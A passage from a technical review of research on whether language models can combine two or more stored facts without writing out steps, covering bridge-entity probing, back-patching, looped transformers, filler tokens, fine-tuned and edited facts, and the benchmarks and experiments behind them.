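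An especially awkward chain in the same data links the Toyota Alphard, a car, to the company Toyota, and the company to its headquarters in the city of Toyota. A model that stops at the company, the bridge entity, still gives the right answer, although stopping there is the typical error on other chains.

Researchers can avoid most of these problems by using invented facts, since no existing text states the combination. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) reports an experiment that fine-tuned models including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o on such facts. The models failed to combine two invented facts but could combine an invented fact with a real one. The successes are strong evidence that latent composition happens, because the models can't have memorised the answers. The failures may have more to do with how fine-tuning stores facts than with composition in general. However,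 Zhang and colleagues found that composition also failed in models trained from scratch if the second fact had never been the second step of a two-hop example in training.

### Looking for the bridge entity

Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, looked for evidence of composition in the hidden states, not only in the answers. They built 45,595 two-hop prompts of 52 types and tested Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion weights.

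To test the first hop, they read the hidden state at the end of "the singer of 'Superstition'" with the logit lens and recorded the probability of the first token of "Stevie Wonder". They then replaced "Superstition" with "Thriller", a song by Michael Jackson. If the model works out who the singer is, that token should be more probable with the original title. Depending on the model, this happened in 71% to 78% of cases at the best layer, compared with 50% by chance.

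For the second hop, they slightly changed the hidden state so that it pointed more strongly to Stevie Wonder. If the model uses the singer to find the mother, its predictions should then become more like those for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". At the best layer, this happened in 61% to 65% of cases, compared with 50% by chance. Larger models were better at the first hop but not at the second.

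For the smallest model, both tests succeeded in at most 46% of cases, compared with 25% by chance. But the tests separately succeeded in 71% and 64% of cases, so both would succeed about 45% of the time (0.71 × 0.64) even if they were unrelated. The joint figure therefore adds little evidence that the two steps work together in a typical prompt. Yang and colleagues note that their method follows only one possible route through the network, so it may also miss some cases where the model combines the two steps.

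The results varied greatly with the type of chain. Prompts that identify a country by its national anthem and then ask for its president passed the first test in 92% to 100% of cases, and the second in 82% to 89%. In the largest model, 12 of the 52 types showed strong evidence for both hops. Countries may make good bridge entities because there are few of them and much is written about each one. A singer or the developer of a video game usually appears in much less text.

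Khandelwal and Pavlick also found that the gap varied widely between tasks, from 20% to 100% for a Llama 3 model with 3 billion weights. Using the logit lens, they found a clear sign of the intermediate step when the model translated a word's antonym, but no sign of the director when it correctly gave the birth year of a film's director. The model may have learned to go straight from the film to the year, as their further tests also suggested. This is plausible because a film's release date narrows down when its director was born.

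A model's overall two-hop accuracy therefore depends heavily on which chains the test includes. It will seem much better at combining facts on a test about countries and capitals than on one about singers and universities.

### Facts from memory and facts from the prompt

In *ImplicitHop*, the most recent large comparison, Detkov, Karish and colleagues (2026) measured how well models combine facts with thinking turned off. They built chains of one to six facts from Wikidata, a public database, using 30 relations that have only one answer, such as a film's director or a person's birth year. The question "In what year was the director of Jaws born?" uses a chain of two facts.

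The researchers removed any chain in which Wikidata directly linked two entities that were not neighbours in the chain. They also removed chains in which an entity's name appeared inside an earlier entity's name, which would rule out the Toyota example. They kept 200 chains of each length. These checks miss some shortcuts, since web pages link many entities that Wikidata does not, and a model can still guess a likely birth year.

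To test composition from memory, the researchers first asked a model for each fact separately and dropped the chain for that model if it missed one. To test composition from the prompt, they stated the facts there but gave every entity an invented name, so the model couldn't rely on stored facts. They also mixed in 16 other chains with the same relations, so the model had to follow the right one from its start.

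Three open models, DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron, correctly answered all questions that required two facts when the facts were in the prompt, but only 37% to 64% when they had to retrieve the facts from memory. On questions that required four or more facts, none scored above 12% from memory.

This drop is larger than a fixed chance of failure at each step would produce. With a fixed failure rate, a model that scored 64% on two-fact questions would succeed at each step 80% of the time (0.8² = 0.64), so it should still get about 41% of four-fact questions right (0.8⁴). Missing facts can't explain the drop, because the models had answered a separate question about every fact in the chain. It seems that either each extra step makes the others harder, or the model has too little computation left to carry them all out before it answers.

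Models also have limits when combining facts given in the prompt, but these appear at a larger number of facts. All three models scored at least 94% with three facts. Kimi then fell to 81% with four facts, 58% with five and 29% with six, while DeepSeek was no better than chance by five facts and Nemotron by six.

In a third condition, the prompt gave the facts with the entities' real names, so the models could use both the prompt and their memory. With six facts, they scored 36% to 71%, compared with 4% to 29% when the prompt used invented names and 2% to 6% from memory alone. Stored facts seem to help a model follow a chain in the prompt, even when it can't follow the chain from memory. Real names may also make guessing easier, and Detkov and colleagues' three conditions don't separate these two effects.

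### When the prompt is not enough

The large models that answer two-hop questions perfectly from the prompt have had much more training than a basic pre-training run. Part 4.2 of *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu, 2025) shows that pre-training on web text may not teach smaller models this skill. Allen-Zhu trained 64 models from scratch, with 1.3 to 8 billion weights, on 1 to 2 trillion tokens, and tested them before any fine-tuning.

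His two-hop test is very simple. In a prompt of about 100 tokens, he gives three people's birth years, states that each of three other people was born in the same year as one of the first three, and asks for the birth year of one of the second group. Random guessing among the three years would be right 33.3% of the time, and nearly all of the models scored within five points of that. Only the transformers with 8 billion weights did better, at about 50%, and most of this advantage disappeared when he added 500 tokens of unrelated text.

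The same models scored at least 99% when the prompt stated the person's birth year directly and contained no unrelated text. They could find a fact in the prompt but could not use one fact to find another. Allen-Zhu therefore recommends adding examples of such reasoning early in pre-training, because later fine-tuning may not easily teach a skill that the model lacks completely. He did not test this advice on these models.

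Further training on suitable examples can help an already trained model considerably. *Transformers Stop Thinking Too Early, and a Tiny LoRA Fixes It* (2026) reports that Qwen3-8B's accuracy on questions about fictional facts given in the prompt fell from 81% with two hops to 26% with five. After the researchers trained a small set of additional weights at one layer on such questions, accuracy was 99% to 100% across this range. It also rose from 23% to 88% on six-hop questions, which were not in the training data. The original model evidently had enough layers for longer chains, but these results don't show that the same training would help with facts the model has to recall from memory.

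Even very large models do poorly when the prompt contains a network of links instead of a chain. Detkov and colleagues gave 15 open models a random network of 50 to 60 points, written as a list of connections. DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron named a neighbour of a given point 99% to 100% of the time, but named a point exactly two steps away only 9% to 40% of the time. This is harder than following a chain because the model also has to exclude direct neighbours. The other 12 models, the largest with 2.8 trillion weights, followed the same pattern.

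### Adding text that says nothing

Models can sometimes answer two-hop questions better if the prompt has meaningless text, such as a row of dots or the numbers from 1 to 50, between the question and the answer. The network computes hidden states for every token of this filler, which gives it more computation to use on the question before it has to answer.

Earlier tests on commercial models found no benefit from filler tokens, but Ryan Greenblatt later found one in newer models, including Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. According to *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026), he raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on three-hop questions from 18% to 34% by adding 300 counting tokens.

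Brauer and colleagues found a similar but smaller effect in two open models. In their two-hop questions, the model has to retrieve a name and give one of its letters, such as the last letter of the capital of the Indian state of Haryana. Filler raised accuracy from 61% to 70% for DeepSeek V3 and from 69% to 75% for Kimi K2. Dots and ordered numbers worked about equally well as filler, but scrambled sequences worked less well in a related task. Filler placed before the question didn't help, which fits the idea that the model uses the extra positions to process the question.

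The second step in these questions is to find a letter in a name, so the results provide little evidence about retrieving a second stored fact. The improvement is also modest compared with the difference between using facts from memory and using facts from the prompt in the Wikidata test.

### What writing out the steps restores

If a model writes "The singer of 'Superstition' is Stevie Wonder" before it answers, the remaining question is "Who is Stevie Wonder's mother?" This should remove most of the difficulty when the model can give each fact separately.

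Khandelwal and Pavlick compared models that think before answering with models of the same generation that don't. The gap was 49% for OpenAI's GPT-4o and 18% for its o4-mini, which thinks first. For DeepSeek, it was 41% without thinking and 31% with it. Each comparison is between different models, so thinking may not be the only cause of the difference. Both OpenAI models can also use external tools, and Khandelwal and Pavlick say the exact causes of the improvement are difficult to identify.

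A gap of 18% to 31% is still surprising, since the models could give the separate facts. The unusual prompts may partly explain it, because writing out steps doesn't help a model that has misunderstood which two steps the examples call for. The researchers also limited the models' thinking to 2,000 tokens, which may have cut some of it short. Neither explanation has been tested, and newer models may do better.

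The order in which a model writes the facts should also matter. If each fact starts with the entity that ended the previous one, the model only has to retrieve one fact at a time, and the last fact ends with the answer. A model that lists the facts in some other order still has to combine them to answer. That task resembles the test with real names in the prompt, where the models missed 29% to 64% of the six-fact questions, although that prompt also contained 16 misleading chains.

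Writing out the steps can't help if the model can't retrieve the bridge entity. Suppose a user asks for the home city of the band that Bobby Paterson formed with three former members of Friends Again. A model with a reversal failure on this fact can't name the band, Love and Money, so it has no bridge entity to write down, even if it could give the home city when asked about the band by name. This failure isn't part of the compositionality gap, because the model can't answer one of the two single questions in the direction that the chain requires.

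## Where the combination of two facts breaks down inside the network

When a model can state both facts behind a two-hop question but still answers it wrong, the failure occurs somewhere in the layers between reading the question and writing the first word of the answer. *Hopping Too Late* (Biran, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024) investigates this failure with prompts such as "The spouse of the performer of 'Imagine' is". The bridge entity is John Lennon and the answer is Yoko Ono. The network has to find Lennon, carry that result to the end of the prompt and look up his spouse there, all within a fixed number of layers.

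Researchers have studied these stages in two kinds of model. Large models pre-trained on web text are closer to the ones people use, but nobody knows which facts their training text had already combined. Researchers control every combination when they train small models from scratch on invented facts, but these models are much simpler. The two kinds of experiment support different conclusions about what goes wrong.

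### The three stages in large pre-trained models

Biran and colleagues built 82,020 two-hop prompts from Wikidata and ran them on six open models with 6.9 to 70 billion weights. They dropped a prompt for a model if the model still gave the answer after they removed part of the prompt, such as a song's title or the words "the performer of". For each model, they compared a few hundred prompts that it completed correctly with a few hundred that it got wrong even though it completed both single facts correctly.

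They read hidden states with Patchscopes, a form of patching that makes the model put a state into words. They copied the state into the end of a new prompt that lists names with short descriptions, such as "Syria: Syria is a country in the Middle East", and let the model continue. If at least one of three continuations was about John Lennon, they concluded that the state encoded him.

At the word "Imagine", researchers could read off the bridge entity in 41% to 78% of cases, usually from a state in the first third of the layers. This worked almost as often for failed prompts as for successful ones. For Llama 3 with 8 billion weights, the figure was 46% for both kinds of prompt. Failed prompts therefore do not usually differ from successful ones in whether the model finds the bridge entity.

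The difference is much larger at the last token, where the researchers could read the final answer in 71% to 86% of successful prompts but only 33% to 65% of failed ones, mostly from the middle and upper layers. They also checked whether information passes from "Imagine" to the last token, partly by blocking attention between the two positions, and found at least one sign that it does in 71% to 97% of cases.

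Biran and colleagues suggest that the second lookup fails because it starts too late. The early layers regularly find the bridge entity, so they hold many facts. If the network finds Lennon only in a middle layer, the fact about his spouse may be stored only in earlier layers, which the computation has already passed.

The timing measurements support this only weakly. In four of the six models, the bridge entity appeared later in failed prompts than in successful ones, by 0.2 to 3 layers on average, and in the other two it appeared slightly earlier. Information also seemed to leave "Imagine" earlier in failed prompts, at layer 20 instead of 29 in the largest model. But the researchers counted any change in the model's output for failed prompts, and only changes that removed the correct answer for successful ones. The looser test for failed prompts may detect a transfer sooner.

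### Back-patching

If the second lookup starts too late, sending the late result back to the early layers should help. Biran and colleagues tested this with a method called back-patching:

1. Run the prompt and save the hidden state at one position from a later layer, such as layer 20.
2. Run the same prompt again, and put the saved state into the same position at an earlier layer, such as layer 8.
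3. Let the network continue from there and write its answer.

The early layers now process a state that already contains the later layers' results. The method adds no outside information and does not require the researchers to know the bridge entity. It produced the right answer for 32% to 66% of the failed prompts, depending on the model and the position.

This figure is the share of prompts for which at least one pair of layers worked. A model with 32 layers has 496 possible pairs, and one with 80 layers has 3,160. Some correct answers may already have been close to being the model's top choice, so that one of many disturbances was enough to put them first. Biran and colleagues also report that accuracy stayed at 100% on prompts the model already answered correctly, but this only means that at least one pair left the right answer in place. A comparison with equally many random disturbances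 would show how much of the recovery comes from the extra computation.

The pattern of successful layer pairs is better evidence for the explanation than the total. At the last token of the prompt, back-patching worked best when it moved a state from the upper layers to the lower ones, as the explanation predicts. In the Llama models, it also worked more often at the last token than at "Imagine", which suggests that the second half of the computation is weaker. Back-patching shows that the weights often hold enough to answer the question, but it is not yet a practical remedy because nobody knows in advance which layers to use. Biran and colleagues expect chain-of-thought prompting to be far more effective.

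### Interference from the bridge entity

Even when the second lookup starts in time, the model can still favor the result of the first. *Back Attention* (Yu, Belinkov and Ananiadou, 2025) tested the 7-billion-weight Llama 2 on 568 chains of three people, using prompts in which the relations follow the first name, such as "Wolfgang Amadeus Mozart's mother's spouse is". Here the bridge entity is Maria and the answer is Leopold. Among three candidates, the model ranked the right answer first in 52.3% of cases, the bridge entity in 42.4%, and the first person's own spouse, here Constanze, in 5.3%. The small models in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* typically made the same mistake.

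The backward-only rule helps explain this, because it makes the state at "mother" the same as in the shorter prompt "Mozart's mother is". The correct completion of that prompt is "Maria", so the upper layers at "mother" prepare to output that name.

Yu and colleagues estimated how much each layer and position contributes to the final prediction. The state at "mother" contributed more in the failed cases than in the successful ones, even though it contains the bridge entity, Maria. Information from that state reaches the last token at about layer 28, which leaves only the last few layers to get from Maria to her husband. Those layers make "Leopold" more probable, but they make "Maria" even more probable.

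This partly fits the timing explanation, but here the upper layers do hold some of the second fact, and the model fails because it promotes the bridge entity more strongly than the answer. Suppressing "Maria" should be enough to bring out "Leopold" if interference is the whole problem, but not if the upper layers lack the second fact.

Yu and colleagues' remedy, back attention, adds a small set of weights that lets a lower layer attend to states from higher layers. The model processes the prompt once, then repeats the computation with this extra input. The researchers added back attention at layer 6 of four models with 3 to 8 billion weights and trained only the new weights. Accuracy on two-hop questions rose from 11.5% to 47.8% for Llama 3, and from 6.5–8.8% to 37.0–42.7% for the other three. The original models had no training on these questions, so some of the gain may come from practice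 with the format. In the one example the researchers show in detail, back attention at the last token attended to the upper layers at "mother", as they intended.

### An eight-layer model that learns every fact

Back-patching and back attention help by giving lower layers access to what higher layers have computed, but their success doesn't explain why the higher layers can't do the second lookup themselves. Zhang and colleagues studied this question in an eight-layer transformer they trained from scratch on facts about symbols.

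Their data has 2,000 entities, 200 relations, and 20 facts per entity. The model trains on all 40,000 facts individually. The researchers also combined 95% of the facts with one another to make two-hop examples and put 273,600 of these into the training data. They never used the other 5% in a two-hop example. The links between entities are random, so the model can't guess an answer from general knowledge.

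The researchers tested the model on four kinds of two-hop question that it had not seen in training. The last column gives the results for a modified, "looped" model.

| First fact | Second fact | Ordinary model (%) | Looped model (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| used in two-hop training | used in two-hop training | 100 | 100 |
| learned only as a single fact | used in two-hop training | over 80 | 97 |
| used in two-hop training | learned only as a single fact | about 0 | 97 |
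| learned only as a single fact | learned only as a single fact | about 0 | 84 |

The ordinary model learns to combine facts, including pairs that never appeared together in training, but only if the second fact was combined with other facts during training. In the "Imagine" example, the model could learn that Lennon's spouse is Yoko Ono and still never use this fact as the second step, if training had presented it only on its own.

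Zhang and colleagues traced the failure to a division of labour between the layers. Their logit-lens readings show the bridge entity clearly by layer 5, after which the final answer begins to emerge. The layers then do the following work, with names in place of the symbols:

| Input | Lower layers | Upper layers |
|---|---|---|
| single fact: Lennon, spouse | look up Yoko Ono | turn this result into output |
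| two-hop question: "Imagine", performer, spouse | look up Lennon | look up Yoko Ono from Lennon and "spouse" |

When a model trains on a single fact, its lower layers find the answer and its upper layers only convert it into output, so the upper layers don't learn to look the fact up. A two-hop question requires the upper layers to look up the second fact, which they can do only for facts they learned from two-hop examples.

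Two tests support this account. For single facts, a simple linear formula predicts the last layer's state almost perfectly from the state at layer 5, as expected if the upper layers only convert a finished result. The formula fits two-hop questions much less well. The researchers also blocked attention in three layers at a time. Blocking layers 6 to 8 had little effect on accuracy for single facts but reduced it to nearly zero for two-hop questions. Blocking the lower layers had the opposite effect.

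### Using the same layers twice

One remedy for a fact stored only in the lower layers is to teach it to the upper layers as well. Zhang and colleagues trained layers 6 to 8 further on the single facts, presented as hidden states instead of symbols. This substantially improved results on the two kinds of question the model had been failing, without any new two-hop examples, but it adds a training stage and has to cover every fact.

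Their preferred remedy is to make the upper four layers share the weights of the lower four. The input then passes through the same four layers twice, so a fact learned for the first lookup is also available for the second. This looped model produced the results in the last column of the table. An appendix gives lower figures of about 80% and 60% for the second and fourth rows, but the improvement on the failing questions is still large.

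Sharing the weights helps only if the second pass can use the first pass's output. Zhang and colleagues compared the state that represents the bridge entity at layer 5 with the state at layer 1 when the entity's own symbol is the input. The similarity, where 1 means the two states point in the same direction, was 0.81 in the looped model and about zero in the ordinary one. An ordinary transformer therefore represents an entity it has inferred differently from one given in the input. Wang and Sun found a similar mismatch behind reversal failure, between the representations of an entity in the question and the same entity as an answer.

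A further experiment shows that combining two facts takes more than upper layers that can look facts up. The researchers kept separate weights but also trained the upper four layers directly on the single facts in their input form. Accuracy rose to nearly 100% when only the second fact was new to combination, but reached just 4% when both were. It fell to about 6% when only the first fact was new to combination, apparently because the extra training disrupted how the model represented bridge entities.

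The looped design also worked on facts about real people from Wikidata. A small GPT-style model answered 79% of questions correctly when the second fact had not appeared in a combined question during training, and 66% when neither fact had. These models also learned from a controlled set of examples, so the experiment doesn't show how much looping would help a large model trained on the web. Zhang and colleagues note that training a model to write out the bridge entity first reaches nearly 100% even on the hardest group, though someone has to supply the intermediate answers for training.

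### What the training data must contain

*How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?* (Ye, Yao and colleagues, 2025) reports the same pattern with a similar model and similar data, and narrows down the cause. The researchers removed some facts from the second position in the two-hop training examples but kept them in the first. The model then failed every time it needed one of these facts as the second step. It also learned sooner to use a fact as the second step when that fact had appeared there more often in training.

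The model learned to answer new combinations from two-hop examples alone, though more slowly than when it also trained on single facts. Training on single facts speeds up learning because the model's state after the first relation is the same in a single question and a two-hop question, so this training also shapes the bridge entity's representation.

The amount of two-hop practice matters too. Zhang and colleagues report that in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* (2024), which used the same kind of symbolic data, models learned to answer new combinations only when training contained more than about 5.4 two-hop examples for each single fact. Even then, they learned only through grokking, an improvement on new questions long after a model has memorised its training data. The ratio was 7.2 in Zhang and colleagues' own experiment, where the ordinary model trained for 3.5 million steps.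 They cite a ratio of about 0.5 for a published set of multi-step questions about Wikipedia.

Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, ran the test in ordinary language. They extended Allen-Zhu and Li's invented biographies by giving each of 100,000 people a friend and an enemy, which allowed two-hop questions such as when someone's friend was born. Each person had five reworded and shuffled biographies. The models answered about 97% of single questions correctly but only about 1% of two-hop questions, and these results did not change as the models grew from 124 million to 774 million weights.

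The researchers then added statements that combine two facts to the pre-training text, but only for one group of people. They tried nine formats, which varied in whether the statements named the friend and whether they were sentences or bare triples. After fine-tuning the model on questions about some people in this group, the researchers tested it on the rest of the group and on people who had never appeared in a combined statement.

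| Combined statements in pre-training | Two-hop accuracy, people in such statements (%) | Two-hop accuracy, other people (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences that name the friend | 2 | 2 |
| Sentences that leave the friend out | 54 | 1 |
| Triples that leave the friend out | 71 | 1 |
| Sentences and triples of both kinds | 76 | 1 |

Naming the friend did not help on its own, probably because the model then practises reading the bridge entity from the text instead of working it out. None of the nine formats helped with the other people. Combined statements in one of the formats also lowered accuracy on single questions about the other people to 40%.

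The 76% may not reflect composition, because the pre-training text contained combined statements about the people in the test. The model could have stored "the birthday of Anya's friend" as one more fact about Anya. Karmim and colleagues conclude that it probably learned associations for particular people instead of a general way to combine facts. Accuracy on three-hop questions supports this, since it stayed at 1% to 2% for everyone. The symbolic experiments are better evidence that small models can compose, because the tested combinations never appeared in training.

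In all of these experiments, learning two facts separately, however well, did not teach an ordinary transformer to combine them. The symbolic experiments also show that the model can combine them only if the second fact has served as the second step in other questions. Karmim and colleagues' results are consistent with this but can't confirm it, because neither fact about the other people in their study had been part of a combination. Their case corresponds to the last row of Zhang and colleagues' table, where both hops are new.

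The same condition might explain why large pre-trained models combine facts best when the bridge entity is a country. Web text often mentions a country's capital or president in connection with something else about the country, so these facts appear as second steps far more often than facts about a singer's mother. Nobody has tested this directly. A test would count such uses in the training text of an open model and check whether the counts predict which chains the model can answer.

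### When the answer appears before the bridge entity

The explanations so far assume that a network completes the first lookup before it starts the second. In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that large pre-trained models don't always work in this order. They applied Patchscopes to GPT-J and the 8-billion-weight Llama 3 on questions with two to four hops. For correctly answered questions, they recorded the earliest layer where they could read each entity. The table shows how often, in Llama 3, the final answer could be read at the last token in an earlier layer than the first bridge entity could be read at the subject.

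| Hops in the question | Questions in which both entities were readable | Answer readable first (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 258 | 37.2 |
| 3 | 185 | 46.0 |
| 4 | 116 | 69.8 |

Liu and colleagues propose that the early layers can raise the probability of several plausible answers before the model has identified the bridge entity, because the last token has access to the whole question. Attention in the deeper layers then selects among these answers. In this view, step-by-step lookup is the most common of several routes, and a model can sometimes reach the answer from the general meaning of the question.

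Researchers tested whether the early signal affects the answer by corrupting one hidden state at a time in an otherwise normal run. In GPT-J, corrupting the early layers at the last few tokens reduced the probability of the right answer more than corrupting them at the subject. The same corruption at the last few tokens had much less effect in Llama 3, the stronger model. The direct route therefore seems to matter most when a model is weak or the question is long.

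The averages are less striking than the individual cases. Across the two models and three question lengths, the answer appeared before the first bridge entity on average only for Llama 3's four-hop questions (layer 4.2 versus 5.6). One of the filters for noisy readings almost eliminated that difference. Readings from such early layers are also unreliable, because the model may name a common country or city by chance. A model that answers each single question correctly may still have used a shortcut on the longer question that combines them.

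An entity can be readable long before the network can use it, which is a further problem for every study that relies on reading out entities. When Ye and colleagues' small model had only memorised its training data and could not yet answer new two-hop questions, the logit lens could already recover the bridge entity from the middle layers in 92.1% of cases. This equally weakens Liu and colleagues' evidence that the answer comes first and Biran and colleagues' evidence that the bridge entity does.

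The inversion result undermines the usual interpretation of back-patching. Moving a late state into an early layer lets the network attempt the second lookup again, but it could equally strengthen an early, tentative answer, as Liu and colleagues suggest. The recovery rates would be the same under either explanation, so they can't show that the bridge entity arrived too late. We can also no longer safely assume that each hop has its own block of layers in a large model, even for two-hop questions.

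Other claims don't depend on the order in which entities become readable. Llama 2 often put Mozart's mother ahead of her husband, regardless of what happened in its early layers. The claim that the second fact must have served as a second step rests on accuracy on new combinations of random facts, which can't be guessed from the wording. The upper-layer explanation rests on experiments that blocked attention or retrained those layers, as well as on readings of entities, but it applies to small transformers with eight layers. Ye and colleagues describe their results as preliminary guidance for large models, which have many more layers and often more than one route to the same fact.

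## Facts added by fine-tuning that are repeated but not used

A model fine-tuned on new facts may repeat them perfectly but fail to use them to answer a longer question. Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026) call this the knowing-using gap in *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*. They trained models on pairs of facts, for example that the gene IGFBP3 is active in embryos and that the drug mecasermin targets IGFBP3. The models learned to answer questions about each fact separately, but they usually failed when a question needed both, such as which drug targets the genes that are active in embryos.

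The compositionality gap measures the same kind of failure on facts from pre-training. Researchers who add facts by fine-tuning can also track how the failure develops by testing the model repeatedly during training.

### Measuring the gap

Dai and colleagues test a model after every pass through the training data, both on the questions it trained on and on new questions that need the same facts. The accuracy gap compares the two scores at the end of training:

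accuracy gap = accuracy on the injected facts − accuracy on the new questions.

The time lag measures how much longer the model takes to use the facts than to memorise them. If M is the first pass after which the model has memorised the facts, and U is the first of ten passes in a row after which it answers the new question correctly, then

time lag = U − M.

A model that memorises two facts by pass 11 and answers the combined question correctly from pass 17 onwards has a lag of six passes. This measure leaves out the worst failures, the questions that the model never answers correctly.

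The facts come from a biomedical database and a database of academic papers. Before fine-tuning, the models correctly answered only 4% to 6% of the questions about single facts. Dai and colleagues then asked the models two kinds of new question. Chaining questions, like the one about mecasermin, are two-hop questions. Intersection questions ask what two facts have in common. For example, the model learns that the protein ALB carries the drug acitretin and that ALB carries propiolactone, then has to name the protein that carries both.

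The table gives the range of final scores for six Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion weights.

| Questions | Biomedical facts (%) | Academic facts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Injected facts, as in training | 98.6–99.8 | 97.4–99.1 |
| Chaining | 7.8–18.2 | 4.6–8.2 |
| Intersection | 77.4–87.4 | 92.8–98.2 |

Intersection questions are easy because the model was already trained to give the answer. "ALB" is the correct answer to the training questions about both propiolactone and acitretin, so a model that ignores one of the drugs will still be correct. It doesn't need to find an unstated bridge entity or compare the two facts. The high intersection scores therefore show little more than that the models can give a stored answer to a reworded question. A better test would use only pairs of drugs that each have several carriers but share just one.

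Chaining questions have a different weakness. Many genes are active in embryos, so a model could name a real drug that targets one of them and still not match the expected answer. This may explain some of the errors, but probably not most, since the models had just memorised which gene to name.

### One question at a time or 1,000 facts at once

The scores in the table come from runs in which Dai and colleagues injected 1,000 facts together. To measure the time lag, they instead fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model for each of 100 questions per task, using only the facts needed for that question, plus some irrelevant ones for the intersection task.

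Chaining accuracy was much higher in these separate runs, at 30% to 33% with LoRA, which trains a small number of added weights, and 30% to 61% when the researchers trained all the weights. But the grading was more lenient. A reply counted as correct if it contained the expected answer or was part of it, whereas the 1,000-fact runs required an exact match. The training settings also differed.

The number of facts probably matters too. Under the stricter grading, a Qwen model correctly answered two of five chaining questions after learning ten facts, while accuracy stayed between 8% and 18% with 100 facts or more. Five questions are too few to show how large the effect is. Even in the most favourable runs, with two new facts and lenient grading, the models failed at least 39% of chaining questions.

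In the separate runs with LoRA, the models memorised the chaining facts after about 10 passes and needed another 5 or 6 to use them. Training all the weights shortened this lag to 2–6 passes, but on intersection questions it lengthened the lag from 1–3 passes to 6–12.

The easier task therefore sometimes had the longer lag. One likely reason is that the models eventually solved about 90% of the intersection questions, including slow cases, while the chaining figure covers only the questions they solved, which were a minority or a small majority. Training also stopped after 30 passes, so a question that a model began to answer after pass 21 could not meet the ten-pass rule and had no measured lag.

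Asking the models to write out two reasoning steps raised chaining accuracy from 8–12% to 13–39% for the three Qwen models trained on 1,000 facts, with the largest gain in the largest model. On intersection questions, accuracy fell from almost 80% to between 24% and 40%. Some of this loss occurred because the researchers counted any reply without the label "Answer:" as wrong.

### Tests for edited facts

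Researchers saw the same problem earlier in model editing, which changes selected weights to replace one fact with another. If an edit gives a country a new head of state, the model should also name the new one when a question identifies the country by one of its citizens. *MQuAKE* (2023) tests for this with questions whose answers should change because of an edit.

According to *Knowledge Editing for Multi-Hop Question Answering Using Semantic Analysis* (2025), one part of the benchmark has 1,000 two-hop, 1,000 three-hop and 1,000 four-hop cases. Another part has 1,868 cases, mostly two-hop, that reflect real changes over time. Each case includes three wordings of the multi-hop question.

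When the edits were real-world changes, every editing method except fine-tuning taught GPT-J the new facts almost perfectly. But the edited models did much worse on the multi-hop questions than the original model. The original model could only have been answering from the old facts, so it was evidently better at combining those than the edited models were at combining the new ones. Chain-of-thought prompting helped substantially. Accuracy fell further when the researchers made many edits at once, as it did in Dai and colleagues' experiments with fine-tuning.

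A model can give a correct final answer after getting an intermediate answer wrong. *PokeMQA* (2023) adds a stricter score, which counts an answer only if the model also gives every intermediate answer correctly. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) scores each hop separately, in 240 questions where the edited fact comes first and 359 where it comes second. Separate scores help distinguish cases where the edit failed or damaged another fact from cases where the model can still give both facts but fails to combine them.

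RippleEdits, a 2024 benchmark by Roi Cohen and colleagues, tests whether editing a fact in a model also changes the facts that depend on it. Dai and colleagues cite RippleEdits and MQuAKE as evidence that models recall edited facts but fail to use them to answer multi-hop questions.

### When both facts are new and when only one is

Fine-tuned models sometimes use a new fact, and *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* gives the clearest evidence of when. Its main experiment uses 693 invented chains of two facts. In one, Russ is married to Hay, and Hay was born in the city of Showing. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3, Qwen 2.5, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o on questions about each fact, worded 30 ways.

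For 450 of the chains, the training data also included the two-hop question, both with a direct answer and with the steps written out. The test used two-hop questions about the other 243 chains. The models recalled the single facts almost perfectly. They did well on the two-hop questions when they wrote out the steps, but no better than chance when they answered directly. The two open models also assigned the right answers no higher probability than randomly shuffled ones, so there was no sign of partial learning.

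The researchers then tested whether the facts were in the wrong layers. If that were the only problem, facts scattered at random would be in a usable order about half the time, so the models should have answered about half of the questions. They trained the first fact of each chain into the lower layers of Llama 3 and the second into higher ones, but accuracy did not improve. This procedure also weakened recall of the single facts, so the test is imperfect. Training a middle layer to represent the bridge entity did not help either, because the model learned to do this only for the chains in its training data.

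The results changed when the second fact was real. The researchers taught Llama 3 invented facts such as "Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favorite programming language is Scala" and asked who created her favourite language. The model had learned in pre-training that Martin Odersky created Scala. Across 17 sets of such facts, it gave the invented fact correctly over 99% of the time and the real one about 65% of the time. It correctly answered about 20% of the questions that required both facts without writing any steps. If none of these answers were guesses, the model combined the facts in just under a third of the cases where it could give both.

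The researchers say the model could not have scored above chance by using shortcuts, but a model might guess some answers about Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's country from her name. Another of their invented facts is that she was born in Finland, and Virtanen is a common Finnish surname. Her name would not help with questions about her programming language, so this shortcut is unlikely to explain the whole result.

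The researchers were surprised by the contrast and suggest that it comes from a mismatch like the one Wang and Sun proposed for reversal failure. Here the mismatch would be between Hay as an answer and Hay as the starting point for another lookup. But this alone can't explain why the real second facts worked, since Scala was also the answer to the invented first fact.

Zhang and colleagues' experiments with symbols suggest a better explanation. Their model could use a new first fact as long as the second fact had already served as the second step in other questions. Pre-training text probably uses facts about Scala this way, but the fine-tuning data never did this with the birthplaces in the test chains. If this explanation is right, a model should fail when a real first fact is followed by an invented second one, which would be a useful test.

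The models also did better than chance when both invented facts appeared in the same training document, but this is weaker evidence that they combined the facts, because training could have linked Russ directly to Showing. When the researchers put facts about ten other chains between the two, accuracy fell to chance. Without fine-tuning, Llama 3 could answer some of the two-hop questions if the prompt contained both facts.

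### The same information in the prompt

Comparing fine-tuning with prompting is fair only if both give the model the same information. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) either fine-tuned Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash on a set of texts or put the whole set into its prompt, except with the largest set. For that one, they put only an eighth of the documents in the prompt, because long prompts made the model less accurate.

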